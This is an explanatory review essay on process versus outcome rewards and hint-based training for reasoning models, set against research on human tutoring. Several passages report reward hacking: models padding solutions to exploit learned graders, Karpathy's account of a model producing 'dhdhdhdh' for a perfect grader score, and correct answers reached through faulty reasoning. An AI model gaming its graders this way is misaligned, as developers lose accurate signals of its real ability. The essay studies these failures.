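Uesato and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model on GSM8K, a collection of word problems for primary-school pupils. In each of five rounds, their most outcome-based method had the model write 96 solutions to each problem, then trained it to imitate the ones with the right answer. Their simplest process-based method trained the model to imitate solutions people had written.

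They also trained two kinds of grader, a process reward model and an outcome reward model. The outcome reward model learned only from whether each solution's final answer was right. They used the graders in training and to choose among 96 finished solutions. To measure the false positive rate, human raters then looked for mistakes in 200 solutions with correct answers from each version of the model.

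| Training | Choice of solution | Wrong answers | False positives among correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers rewarded | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions imitated | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Answers rewarded | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions imitated | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions imitated | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
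| Outcome reward model's scores rewarded | Outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Human solutions imitated, then outcome reward model's scores rewarded | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Human solutions imitated, then process reward model's scores rewarded | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Models trained with outcome-based and process-based methods got nearly the same number of answers wrong, but directly rewarding correct answers led to many more false positives, in which the model reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. In one, about face masks, the model correctly worked out that someone uses six a day. It then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied by two, and got the right answer for two days.

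Uesato and colleagues conclude that a low false positive rate requires step feedback or a reward model that imitates it. Their outcome reward model seems to imitate step feedback, even though it was trained only on final answers. Its scores agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time and with the final-answer labels only 77%. The researchers suspect that recognising a sound step was easier for the model than working out the answer.

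However, imitating human solutions is closer to studying worked examples than to getting feedback on one's own steps. Only the comparisons between the two graders isolate the effect of step labels, and the differences there are tiny. Compared with the outcome reward model, the process reward model led to slightly fewer false positives when it chose solutions (3.5% against 4.4%) and slightly more when it was used for training (3.8% against 3.4%). A model that imitated human solutions and was then rewarded for its answers also reached 3.7% when the outcome reward model chose its solutions. So most of the improvement seems to have come from the human solutions and from having a grader of either kind, rather than from labels on the model's own steps.

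The rates are also imprecise because raters often disagreed. The 19.8% rate would be 7.9% if a mistake counted only when both raters saw it, and 31.7% if one rater was enough.

### Step labels for choosing answers

*Let's Verify Step by Step* used a stronger model based on GPT-4, harder problems from a collection called MATH, and a much larger set of labels. Its process reward model chose a solution with the correct answer for 78.2% of 500 test problems. It did better than an outcome reward model, and its lead grew as the number of solutions to choose from increased. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions to each, the process reward model got 72.9% right, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

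The two graders had learned from different solutions, so the researchers ran a smaller, fairer comparison. They trained small graders on identical solutions, using the large process reward model in place of human labellers. One kind of grader learned which steps were right, another learned only whether the whole solution was sound, and a third learned only whether the final answer matched the key. The first did best because its labels showed where the mistakes were. The third did worst because its training data counted solutions with faulty reasoning as correct whenever they reached the right answer.

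OpenAI used the step labels only to train the grader and did not use any of these scores to train the model that wrote the solutions. *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), OpenAI's announcement of the results, describes a model trained by "rewarding each correct step of reasoning", which readers could easily mistake for reinforcement learning. The tests also did not measure how often the chosen solutions had sound reasoning, because software checked only their final answers. The results are good evidence that step labels produce a better judge of finished solutions, at least in mathematics, but not that rewarding steps produces a better problem solver.

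### Why DeepSeek rewarded answers

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek taught a large model to reason by rewarding it almost entirely for final answers. The first version, R1-Zero, earned one reward for a correct answer and another for putting its reasoning and answer in the right format. Software checked mathematics answers against a key and ran the model's programs on test cases. On a 2024 American mathematics competition for strong school pupils, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

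For each question, the model wrote 16 attempts, and the training program scored each one against the others:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Here *r*ᵢ is the reward for attempt *i*, and *A*ᵢ determines how strongly training makes that attempt more or less likely. Leaving the format reward aside, suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so *A*ᵢ is about +1.73 for each correct attempt and −0.58 for each wrong one. If only one attempt is correct, its *A*ᵢ is about +3.87, so a rare success has a large influence. If all 16 fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. This is one reason some developers give models hints on hard problems.

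When a false positive scores +1.73, training strengthens its faulty lines as much as its sound ones. A faulty line becomes less common only if, across many questions, it appears more often in wrong attempts than in correct ones.

DeepSeek had also tried process reward models and gives three reasons for setting them aside. First, a single step is hard to define in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to tell whether a step is correct, because automatic labels may be poor and human labels are too expensive to collect at scale. Third, DeepSeek says that training on a learned grader inevitably leads to reward hacking, and that retraining the grader to keep up takes more computing power and complicates the process. It found process reward models good at choosing among finished solutions, but not worth the extra computation in large-scale reinforcement learning.

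A model can easily exploit a learned grader by padding its solutions. Suppose a grader gives 0.95 to lines that only restate the question and 0.80 to lines that make progress. A solution with four useful lines averages 0.80, but adding 12 lines of restatement raises the average to 0.91. Multiplying the scores would prevent this, but it would favour solutions that skip steps, because every extra line lowers the product. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that models trained on a learned grader's scores can exploit systematic flaws in them without reasoning any better. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) similarly notes that checking answers by fixed rules had made rewards harder to game, and that using a learned grader for steps brings the problem back.

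DeepSeek's experience is useful evidence because few groups have trained models on that scale, but DeepSeek gives no figures for its attempts with process reward models and says they might still work. It also had another reason to reward only answers, since human ideas about good reasoning might stop the model from finding better methods.

The final R1 model learned from more than whether its answers were correct. Because R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, DeepSeek first trained R1 on thousands of readable examples and later added a reward for keeping to one language. DeepSeek also used learned graders to reward helpful and harmless responses, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps, since longer use could lead to reward hacking. Those graders judged whole responses or summaries rather than individual reasoning steps, so models can exploit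 graders other than process reward models.

### How much a final answer reveals about the steps

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* proves that, under certain conditions, outcome supervision loses less information than it seems to by giving a whole solution one score. Suppose each step has a hidden reward and the final score is the sum of these rewards. Someone with enough scored solutions can then estimate the reward for each step, much as a shopper could work out the price of each item from a pile of receipts that show only totals. Any method designed for step feedback can then use the data with these estimates filled in.

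Outcome supervision may need more data than process supervision, but according to the theorem the extra amount grows only as a power of the number of steps. In the theorem's main error bound, four times as many steps make the error eight times as large, other things being equal. Since the error shrinks with the square root of the number of solutions, making up for this takes 64 times as many solutions, which is far fewer than if the number needed doubled with every extra step.

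The main condition is coverage, which means that the solutions in the data must include the steps the newly trained model will take. If the new model takes a certain step in 30% of its solutions and the old one took it in 1%, the ratio is 30, and a larger ratio means a larger error. If the old model never took that step, the theorem guarantees nothing. Coverage only has to hold for individual steps in a given situation, whereas earlier analyses relied on the ratio for whole solutions, which can be much larger. Suppose the new model is twice as likely as the old one to take each of ten steps, and the situations are equally common under both models. The ratio for each step is 2, but the ratio for the whole solution is 2 to the power of 10, or 1,024.

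For language models, this advantage depends on what counts as the same situation. If a situation is all the text written so far, two solutions that differ in their first line never share a situation again, and the two ratios become equal. The theorem is useful only if many differently worded solutions pass through effectively the same point, such as having established that *x* = 5.

The theorem also concerns how to earn the highest total reward. When the total is just a mark for the final answer, a false positive, which reaches the right answer through faulty steps, earns full marks, and no amount of data will reveal the faults. So the theorem covers learning to get answers right but not learning to reason soundly.

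Emadi is more pessimistic about long chains of steps. In Emadi's model, each later step blurs the difference between a good and a bad earlier step, so the information the final result contains about a step shrinks exponentially with the number of steps that follow it. Suppose each later step has a 95% chance of being right and the language model never repairs a mistake. With 50 steps to go, a sound first step leads to a correct answer only 8% of the time, while a faulty one never does. Most attempts that begin well fail anyway, so it takes many attempts to notice that the first step matters.

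Emadi uses the term "critical horizon" for how far back from the end final results remain informative. In an example from chip manufacturing, each stage preserves 85% of the signal, and 10,000 finished wafers are enough to judge stages up to about 47 steps from the end. Ten times as many wafers would add only about 14 steps. If each stage preserved 90%, the horizon for 10,000 wafers would be 72 steps. Having a model write more attempts from the same point helps less than adding independent attempts would, because attempts from the same point tend to succeed or fail together. If their results have a correlation of 0.1, even an unlimited number of them gives no more information than ten independent attempts.

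The two results are compatible. Emadi notes that in this setting the ratio in the coverage condition grows exponentially with the number of steps, so the theorem's guarantee becomes useless. How quickly the signal fades determines which result better describes real training. Answer rewards worked well for R1, even though it wrote an average of 8,793 tokens (words or parts of words) on competition problems, so the fading can't always be severe. One possible reason is that the model learned to notice and fix its mistakes. An early mistake then affects the answer less, though answer feedback also does less to discourage it.

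If the signal fades too quickly, developers don't have to check every step. A check partway through provides a new signal at full strength, and evenly spaced checks work best when every step weakens the signal equally.

### Learning to check steps from answers alone

Fan and colleagues trained language models as graders without any step labels. A model read a solution, reasoned about it in writing, marked each step as right or wrong, and then judged whether the whole solution was correct. It earned a reward only for the final judgment. A model that checks the steps carefully should judge the solution correctly more often, so this training should also strengthen careful checking.

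In mathematics, training a small Qwen model this way on 3,200 labelled solutions raised its score from 60.3 to 85.2 out of 100 on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first mistake in a solution or recognising that there is none. A somewhat larger model trained on OpenAI's human step labels scored 56.5, although it had a different starting point and did not write out its reasoning. The written reasoning was essential, since training improved a closely related model's score by only 0.7 points when it had to give its labels immediately, compared with 13.9 when it reasoned first.

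The method depends on a close link between steps and answers. On tasks where a model uses tools over many turns, the same Qwen model's score for finding the first mistake rose only from 43.7% to 49.1%. Attempts at these tasks often fail because of something the model didn't do, so no single step is clearly wrong. One older Qwen model kept getting better at judging whole solutions even after its step checking had started to get worse, perhaps because it had learned a shortcut to the final judgment.

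Better step checking also barely improved the model's choice of answers. When the Qwen model picked from eight solutions to each problem, its accuracy averaged 72.8% before this training and 73.3% after. Perfect choices would have given 78.1%. Fan and colleagues did not use their graders to train a problem solver, so it is unclear whether a model in training would exploit them as easily as models exploit other learned graders.

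### Answer accuracy

Fixed rules can check some steps without a learned grader. Palandye and colleagues did this on GSM8K by comparing each calculation in a model's solution with those in a reference solution. They trained a very small model, with half a billion parameters, on five mixtures of process and outcome rewards.

| Share of process reward (*λ*) | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| 1 (steps only) | 63.7% |
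| 0.9 | 61.1% |
| 0.5 | 57.4% |
| 0.1 | 49.3% |
| 0 (answers only) | 53.8% |

Process rewards clearly did better here, probably because a small model often fails at every attempt. The model made five attempts at each problem, and if it solves a problem 10% of the time, all five attempts fail in 59% of cases. Outcome rewards then give it nothing to learn from, while process rewards still give higher scores to the attempts that got further. But the process reward also used reference solutions, which contain much more information than an answer key. And each result comes from a single training run, so the odd dip at *λ* = 0.1 may be chance.

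Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, found no such advantage. They mainly used chess, where a model had to find the best move. The model first learned to write its analysis in a fixed format, with claims such as which piece a move captures and how likely the move is to win. Software could check each claim against the rules or a strong chess program. They then trained some models with rewards for answers alone and others with rewards for both answers and claims. The table also includes an experiment on GSM8K, where the software checked arithmetic.

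| Model and task | Measure | Before reinforcement learning | Answers rewarded | Answers and steps rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, chess | Best move found | 21.2% | 53.4% | 53.6% |
| | Move agrees with own analysis | 96.1% | 72.1% | 97.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, chess | Best move found | 21.5% | 54.1% | 54.5% |
| | Move agrees with own analysis | 97.8% | 31.2% | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | Correct answers | 44.6% | 76.0% | 76.3% |
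| | Answer agrees with own reasoning | 82.1% | 62.1% | 88.9% |
| | Correct arithmetic in steps | 63.8% | 65.8% | 90.5% |

Adding step rewards raised accuracy by less than half a percentage point in all three cases. These small gains, the similar error rates in 2022 and R1's success suggest that outcome supervision is usually enough for accurate answers when software can check them and the model already succeeds some of the time. Step feedback probably helps more when successes are rare, as with the half-billion-parameter model, or when the chain of steps is very long. The case for step labels is stronger when a developer only wants to choose among finished solutions.

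### Soundness of the reasoning

The Llama-based model did much worse by this standard after training on answers alone, choosing a move that contradicted its own analysis in nearly 70% of positions. It had become much better at chess, but its written reasons were now nearly useless for explaining its moves. Rewarding the claims as well as the answers prevented this without reducing accuracy.

Part of that improvement is unsurprising, because Kim and colleagues tested the models on the kinds of claims they had rewarded. For a broader assessment, they had three other language models rate, from 1 to 5, the quality of the reasoning of versions that were about equally good at finding the best move. Models trained with step rewards averaged 3.4 and 3.3, and models trained only on answers averaged 2.6 and 2.3. But the models trained only on answers had not learned the fixed format, and the gap was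 much larger for clarity than for relevance, so the scores may partly reflect tidy presentation.

Process rewards don't guarantee sound reasoning either. In a sample of 45 problems from Palandye and colleagues, only 22% of solutions from the model trained on steps alone were logically valid, compared with 40% for the model trained on answers alone and 56% for the untrained model. These figures contradict their abstract, which states that training on steps alone improved the validity of the reasoning. The model trained on steps alone wrote long solutions that often contradicted themselves. The reward counted correct calculations, and a solution can contain many of those without making sense as a whole. Software that checks steps by fixed rules may be harder to exploit than a learned grader, but it still rewards only the properties it checks.

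The mixture with 90% process reward had the highest share of valid solutions, at 60%, and nearly the highest accuracy. A sample of 45 is too small to establish the best proportion, but rewarding both steps and answers also worked for Kim's chess models and for the forecasters. It makes sense that an answer check would catch solutions whose steps look right but don't reach the correct answer.

There is therefore fairly good evidence that models trained with outcome supervision alone more often give correct answers with faulty reasoning, and that step feedback can reduce this problem if the checks cover what matters. But all of these experiments judged the reasoning that a model writes down. Uesato and colleagues caution that this text doesn't necessarily reflect the computation that produces the answer, so a model could learn to write sound steps and still get its answers in some other way.

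## Language models given hints that are later withdrawn

Some models, such as DeepSeek-R1, are trained by comparing their attempts at a problem. If every attempt fails, the model learns nothing from that problem, whereas a student who fails repeatedly may at least find out what doesn't work.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem, each with a 1% chance of success. All eight fail with a probability of 0.99⁸, or about 92%, so the model has a successful attempt to learn from only about 8% of the time. If a hint raises the success rate to 30%, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.7⁸, or about 94%.

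Several groups have therefore trained models with hints and then taken the hints away, since users won't supply any. Only some of the attempts need a hint. Phan, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization*, had a model make four attempts without a hint and four with one. In the example above, at least one of the eight attempts would succeed 77% of the time (1 − 0.99⁴ × 0.7⁴). They prove that such a split is more likely to produce a success than eight unaided attempts whenever the hint raises the success rate at all.

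Hints save more time on harder problems. In a simplified case with one right and one wrong response, suppose a model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts and makes eight attempts per round. Without hints, it needs on average at least 125 rounds before training changes it at all. At one success in 10,000, it needs at least 1,250. Phan and colleagues prove that with good enough hints, each tenfold drop in the starting success rate adds only a roughly fixed number of rounds.

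### Revealing a solution in pieces

Phan and colleagues start with problems that come with a reference solution. In their main experiments, they cut each solution into two halves and go through the whole set of problems three times:

1. In the first pass, the model gets no hints. If all its attempts at a problem fail, the software reveals the first half of the solution in the next pass.
2. In each later pass, the model makes four attempts without a hint, and ordinary outcome supervision applies to them.
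3. If the problem has a hint, the model makes four more attempts. The prompt now includes the hint, an earlier answer by the model and that answer's score.
4. The software keeps a solution written with the hint only if it scores higher than every unaided attempt.
5. Training makes the model more likely to write the kept solution when it sees the problem alone.
6. After each pass, the software reveals another piece if every unaided attempt failed, and hides a piece if any of them succeeded.

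The fifth step is essential, because otherwise the model would only learn to solve problems that come with hints.

In one of their examples, the model had to work out how many sets of planets people could colonise with 12 units of colonists. Five Earth-like planets take 2 units each, and six Mars-like planets take 1 unit each. Without help, the model answered 110, because it had counted a combination with eight Mars-like planets. The hint contained little more than the fact that the two kinds of planet take different numbers of units, and it ended mid-word. With that hint and its earlier answer in the prompt, the model ruled out combinations that used more planets than there were and got the right answer, 100.

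In a less encouraging example, the model had to find the smallest perfect square above 1 whose number of factors is also a perfect square. It first reached the right answer, 36, through a meaningless argument about perfect numbers, and scored 0 because the answer wasn't in the required format. On the next attempt it fixed the format, kept much of the argument and earned full marks, so the method would train the model to repeat a false positive. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that their check guarantees a better score but not better reasoning.

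The rule for hiding pieces is also much more lenient than a human tutor. With four attempts, a hint is more likely to shrink than to grow once the model's unaided success rate passes 16%. A hint that shrinks too early can grow back after a later failure, but with only three passes, training ends before this can happen.

Phan and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-3B, a model with three billion parameters. Its average score on four mathematics benchmarks was 16.1% before training, 19.7% after reinforcement learning without hints and 26.8% after training with hints. About 20% of problems had a hint in the second pass and 15% in the third.

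The improvement is large, but the hints may mostly have sped up learning. Wang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Tell the Answer, Truly Guide the Reasoning During RL Rollouts*, trained the same model and used the same four benchmarks. Their model reached 29.0% without hints, more than Phan and colleagues' model reached with hints. They trained for ten passes instead of three, which could explain the difference, though the training problems weren't identical either.

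### Other kinds of hint

Wang and colleagues think showing a model part of the solution encourages it to complete the rest mechanically. Their method, HINT, instead gives general advice on how to approach the problem, and only when every unaided attempt has failed. It also reduces the influence of updates that look unstable. The benefit was largest on the hardest problems. On the most difficult of the five levels in MATH-500, accuracy was 66.4% with HINT, compared with 58.2% for both ordinary reinforcement learning and a method that reveals the start of the solution. On the two easiest levels, every method scored above 92%.

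*Scaf-GRPO* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) combines general and specific hints. For the first 15% of training the model gets no help, because some problems look hard only until it has learned the answer format. After that, if every attempt at a problem fails, the software first offers the relevant concept or formula, then an outline of a plan, and finally concrete calculation steps. The hints stop as soon as the model succeeds, and the successful attempt replaces one of the failed ones. With the full sequence, the model averaged 50.9% on seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 48.4% when the software went straight to the calculation steps.

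In *Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter*, Fang, Lin and colleagues (2026) choose hints by each step's importance. A stronger language model breaks the reference solution into steps and rates them from 1 to 5. The hardest problems start with the three most important steps as hints. Every second time a problem comes up in training, the software removes the least important remaining step, so all three are gone after the problem has come up six times.

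A puzzle from their paper shows why it matters which steps are given as hints. A farmer has chickens, rabbits and geese. At night, the chickens hide their heads and the geese stand on one foot, yet the number of visible feet minus the number of visible heads is the same as by day. There are 56 feet by day, so how many heads are visible at night? The first three steps of the solution are only the counts and the differences. The fourth is to set the differences equal, which shows that there are as many geese as chickens and leads easily to the answer, 14. The model failed all 16 attempts without hints. It succeeded once in 16 attempts when given the first three steps, and seven times when given the three most important ones.

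Showing a model the first half of every solution led to an average score of 56.5% on six benchmarks, compared with 60.4% for showing the first quarter and 62.6% for showing the most important steps. This resembles the finding by Renkl and colleagues that students learn most about the steps they have to do themselves, since both results suggest that a step's position matters less than its content.

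The table compares the four methods with reinforcement learning without hints. None of the tests included hints. Scores are comparable only within a row, because the groups used different benchmarks or amounts of training.

| Study | Model | Trained without hints | Trained with hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | 19.7% | 26.8% |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | 29.0% | 33.8% |
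| | Qwen2.5-7B | 39.9% | 42.9% |
| | Llama3.1-8B | 10.6% | 12.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.6% | 41.5% |
| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 45.2% | 50.9% |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 41.5% | 44.9% |
| | Llama-3.2-3B | 26.1% | 28.8% |
| | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 50.6% | 53.6% |
| Fang and colleagues | R1-Distill-7B | 58.8% | 62.9% |

Hints helped in every case, by about two to seven percentage points. Some headline figures sound more dramatic. For example, Zhang and colleagues report a 44% relative gain on a 2024 competition with only 30 problems, where the model went from nine right answers to thirteen.

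Help can also be feedback on a failed attempt. Phan and colleagues trained a model to combine four numbers into 24. They gave one version traces of a solution and told another only what was wrong with its own attempt, for example that the result was 12 too low. The first scored 40.0% and the second 36.7%. Every score in that comparison is a multiple of 3.33%, which suggests a test of 30 problems, so the two versions probably differed by one problem. Specific feedback may therefore help nearly as much as showing part of the solution, but the test is too small to be sure.

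### Does it matter that the hints go away?

Phan and colleagues compared their method with one that always showed the model the full solution during training. They tested the models trained with each method on mathematics problems with images.

| Help during the test | Always trained with the full solution | Trained with hints only after failures |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | 95.2% | 93.8% |
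| None | 33.6% | 38.4% |
| Solution in scrambled order | 20.4% | 25.5% |

The model that always had the full solution was slightly better at using one and clearly worse without one. It also learned to give very short answers, because it could copy the result from the prompt. But the two methods also differ in how much they reveal, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of withdrawing the hints.

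Fang and colleagues come closer to doing so. They began training two copies of a model with the same selected steps as hints, then withdrew the hints from only one. That copy averaged 62.6% and the other 60.8%. The difference is small, and they don't report how much scores vary between training runs. They also list a "no hints" model at 55.5%, but its scores match the untrained model's on every benchmark, so it can't show what training without hints would have achieved.

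The 1.8-point difference, if real, may come from more practice without hints rather than from withdrawing them gradually. A model that keeps its hints gets less practice with problems in the form used in the test. Removing all the hints at once, halfway through, might work just as well. Renkl and colleagues made the equivalent comparison in students, testing fading against full examples followed by whole problems. None of these experiments on models included that comparison.

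Zhang and colleagues tested when hints should begin. Giving hints from the start of training lowered the average score by nearly five percentage points, a relative drop of 9.2%. Delays of anywhere from 10% to 40% of the training time gave similar results. The researchers conclude that early hints make the model dependent on them.

This resembles productive failure, in which students struggle with a problem before the lesson. Kapur's students are supposed to gain something from the struggle itself, but a model learns nothing from a set of attempts that all fail. During the delay, the model improves by working on other problems, where some of its attempts succeed.

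### Worked examples in the prompt

For models to show expertise reversal, the same help would have to benefit weaker models and harm stronger ones. The easiest way to test for this is to put worked examples in the prompt. Prompting leaves the model unchanged, so these tests measure how well a model performs with help, not what it learns from that help.

DeepSeek found that examples in the prompt consistently lowered R1's performance, and advised users simply to describe the problem and the output format they wanted. *From Harm to Help* (2025) reports the same for every reasoning model in its experiments. Accuracy fell on both benchmarks even though the examples were relevant to the problem, and it fell further with more examples. Some of these models had been trained on R1's written reasoning, and the examples came from the same source, so an unfamiliar style can't easily explain the harm.

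Those results show that examples can harm strong models, but a reversal also requires that examples help weaker ones. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) offers some evidence of this. Examples didn't improve the reasoning of recent strong models, though they may help weaker ones. The examples mainly showed the models the expected answer format. A flaw in common testing software had also made models look worse without examples than they were.

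Here the benefit disappears but doesn't turn into harm, so this is at most a partial reversal. The researchers also conclude that strong models tend to ignore the examples, but Kalyuga's explanation of the human effect depends on experts finding it hard to ignore guidance they don't need.

Other experiments don't fit a reversal. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) compares models of different sizes with no examples and in five conditions with examples. The smallest Gemma model scored 52.7% without examples and between 28.8% and 46.1% with them, while the largest Qwen model did better with examples in four of the five conditions. But larger models aren't always better at the task. Without examples, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 93.6% and a 70-billion-parameter one scored 81.8%. Examples lowered the smaller Llama's score in all five conditions and raised the larger one's in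 four. Judged by skill at this task, the Llama results look like a reversal, but the Gemma and Qwen results still don't.

Examples can also help very strong models. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) includes tests of three commercial models on a task of tracking the connections between words in a network. All three did substantially better with examples, and GPT-6.1-Terra got more than 80% right with 32 of them. The models had to answer with little or no written reasoning. That may be why the examples helped, since a model that can reason at length needs them less.

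### The same help in training

Training experiments are a better comparison with human studies, because the models are tested after the help is withdrawn. In *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization*, Lee, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave the same kind of help to four Qwen3.5 models of different sizes, using questions about images. If a model got fewer than half of its attempts at a question right, it could receive two extra versions of the question. One included a correct solution from a larger model and one of the smaller model's own wrong solutions, both unlabelled. The other listed the smaller model's wrong answers, labelled as wrong.

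On 16 benchmarks with images, the smallest model, with 0.8 billion parameters, gained 9.3 percentage points over its untrained version. The gain fell to 5.2 points at 2 billion parameters, 4.0 at 4 billion and 2.8 at 9 billion. Part of this decline is probably because stronger models had less room to improve. The smallest model scored 41.0% before training, and the next smallest scored 56.8%.

*SCOPE-RL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) follows the opposite pattern. It breaks hard problems into sub-questions that lead up to the main one. The model sees the sub-questions but not their answers, and earns credit for each right answer as long as all its earlier answers were right too. This combines guidance with process supervision. A second stage of training rewards correct solutions for containing useful steps. The full method raised the accuracy of a model with 8 billion parameters from 55.8%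 to 66.4%, and that of a model with 0.6 billion from 26.1% to 32.1%.

The next table compares these results with those of the two earlier studies that tested the same help on a smaller and a larger model from the same family. Gains are in percentage points over reinforcement learning without the help.

| Study | Smaller model | Gain | Larger model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 0.8 billion | 4.8 | 2 billion | 2.8 |
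| Wang and colleagues | 3 billion | 4.8 | 7 billion | 3.0 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1.5 billion | 3.9 | 7 billion | 5.7 |
| Liu and colleagues | 0.6 billion | 6.0 | 8 billion | 10.6 |

The smaller model gained more in two studies and the larger one in the other two. A very small model may sometimes gain less because it fails even with help and so has no successes to learn from. The help did not harm the stronger model in any of the studies.

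That is weak evidence against a reversal, because all four methods give help only on problems the model mostly or always fails. A stronger model therefore gets less help, but in studies of expertise reversal, the experts get the guidance whether or not they need it. A proper test would give models of different strengths the same hints on the same problems, including some the stronger models can already solve, and then test them all without hints.

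### A similar pattern with a different cause

Such a test might well find a reversal, for reasons unrelated to human memory. When a model's attempts all succeed, they all get the same score, and the model learns as little as when they all fail. Suppose a stronger model solves a problem half the time without help and 95% of the time with a hint. The table shows how often eight attempts would include both successes and failures, the mix that training requires.

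| Model | Success rate per attempt | Chance of a mixed result |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker, without hint | 1% | 8% |
| Weaker, with hint | 30% | 94% |
| Stronger, without hint | 50% | 99% |
| Stronger, with hint | 95% | 34% |

The hint makes training far more productive for the weaker model and much less productive for the stronger one. On a graph, this would look like the expertise reversal effect, but Kalyuga attributes that effect to wasted working memory, which is not a factor in this calculation.

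The benefit for weaker models has a different cause too. For Sweller's beginners, searching for a solution uses up the capacity they need for learning. A model that fails every attempt lacks only a success to reward, and a hint can help it reach one. In principle, a developer could get the same result without hints by running thousands more attempts, but giving Sweller's beginners more problems to search through wouldn't remove the overload.

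Phan and colleagues cite research on worked examples, fading and productive failure as their inspiration, and Lee and colleagues named their method after Lev Vygotsky's "zone of proximal development", the range of tasks that a learner can do only with some help. The results of these experiments resemble the findings on guidance and expertise in people, but they don't confirm the theories behind those findings, because a training method can work for reasons unrelated to the theory that inspired it. The evidence also comes from small models, with at most 9 billion parameters.

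A cause shared by models and people is more plausible for the prompting results. Prompting involves no reward, so missing reward can't explain why examples lower the accuracy of reasoning models. Redundant material may distract the models in some way, but nobody has shown that this distraction works like overload in people.

Dependence on help is the closest match. Students who can ask a tutor for the final hint sometimes copy the answer, and a model that always sees the full solution can do the same. In both cases, the learner gets the mark without doing the work the problem was meant to teach. In a simulation by Phan and colleagues that allowed this shortcut, a model that was always given the full solution got 71% of the hard training problems right but only 1% of new ones, no better than guessing, even though it was trained to respond to the problem alone.

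## How models in training differ from human students

Some students get marks without doing the work, even in lessons whose designers tried to prevent it. In *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom* (2004), Baker, Corbett and colleagues watched 70 pupils aged about 12 to 14 learn to draw scatterplots with Cognitive Tutor software. Some pupils asked for one hint after another until the software gave them the answer. Others typed 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on until it accepted a number. The researchers called this "gaming the system".

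Observers watched each pupil about eight times, for 20 seconds at a time. Pupils spent about 3% of the time gaming and 11% chatting about other things. But pupils who gamed more scored clearly lower on the final test (a correlation of −0.38), while the link between chatting and scores was weak enough that it could be due to chance (−0.19).

The eight pupils who gamed most averaged 44% on the test, compared with 78% for the 53 who were never seen gaming. The eight also knew less at the start, so Baker and colleagues compared them with the non-gamers whose pretest scores were just as low. Those pupils averaged 68%. The 24-point gap is large, but with only eight frequent gamers it could be chance (*p* = 0.10).

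A model can game a grader in much the same way. Andrej Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI in its early years, described an example in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. Developers were training a model on mathematics problems, with another language model as the grader. The reward suddenly jumped to the maximum because the model was producing solutions that started sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh", a string that the grader had never encountered and happened to score as perfect.

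With both pupils and models, fixing one exploit can lead to another that needs its own fix. Baker and colleagues warn that pupils will find new ways around a redesigned tutor. Karpathy says developers can teach the grader to reject nonsense such as "dhdhdhdh", but the new grader will have other weaknesses.

Models and pupils differ in what they learn from exploiting a loophole. A pupil who clicks through the hints finishes the lesson knowing little about scatterplots, but is still the same kind of pupil. A model learns the trick itself, because training rewards it, and what began as a rare accident can become the model's usual answer. Every pupil in the study had access to the same loopholes, and three-quarters of them were never seen using one.

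### Motivation and self-consciousness

Pupils who gamed frequently spent no more time than others chatting or staring into space, so boredom doesn't explain the gaming well. Baker and colleagues suspect that these pupils either cared more about finishing than about learning, or no longer believed they could learn the material. The researchers suggest encouraging pupils who are stuck, or showing teachers a meter of each pupil's effort. By contrast, a developer whose model exploits a grader has to change the reward or stop training earlier.

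Several of the findings on feedback also depend on what learners want and how they see themselves. Kluger and DeNisi argued that feedback sometimes does harm partly because it draws attention to the self, and Fyfe's experiments gave tentative evidence that children did worse when they were wrong in front of an adult. Human tutors seem to know this. In one study that VanLehn describes in *What Do Human Tutors Do?*, tutors openly acknowledged only 24% of students' errors. Tutors often pause or ask a question instead, which lets the student find the mistake and save face. Even praise had a small negative effect in Kluger and DeNisi's data (*d* = −0.17).

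A numerical reward can't embarrass a model the way feedback can embarrass a student. The formula that turns rewards into changes to the model has no term for how the model regards itself, and a score of 0 has the same effect whoever assigns it. This conclusion comes from how the training works, not from experiments on motivation in models.

Models given feedback in words may learn to follow criticism even when it is wrong, according to *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of such methods by Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026). A student who does this may be anxious or eager to please, whereas a model may do it simply because agreeing with criticism earned rewards in training.

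### One mark for a whole attempt

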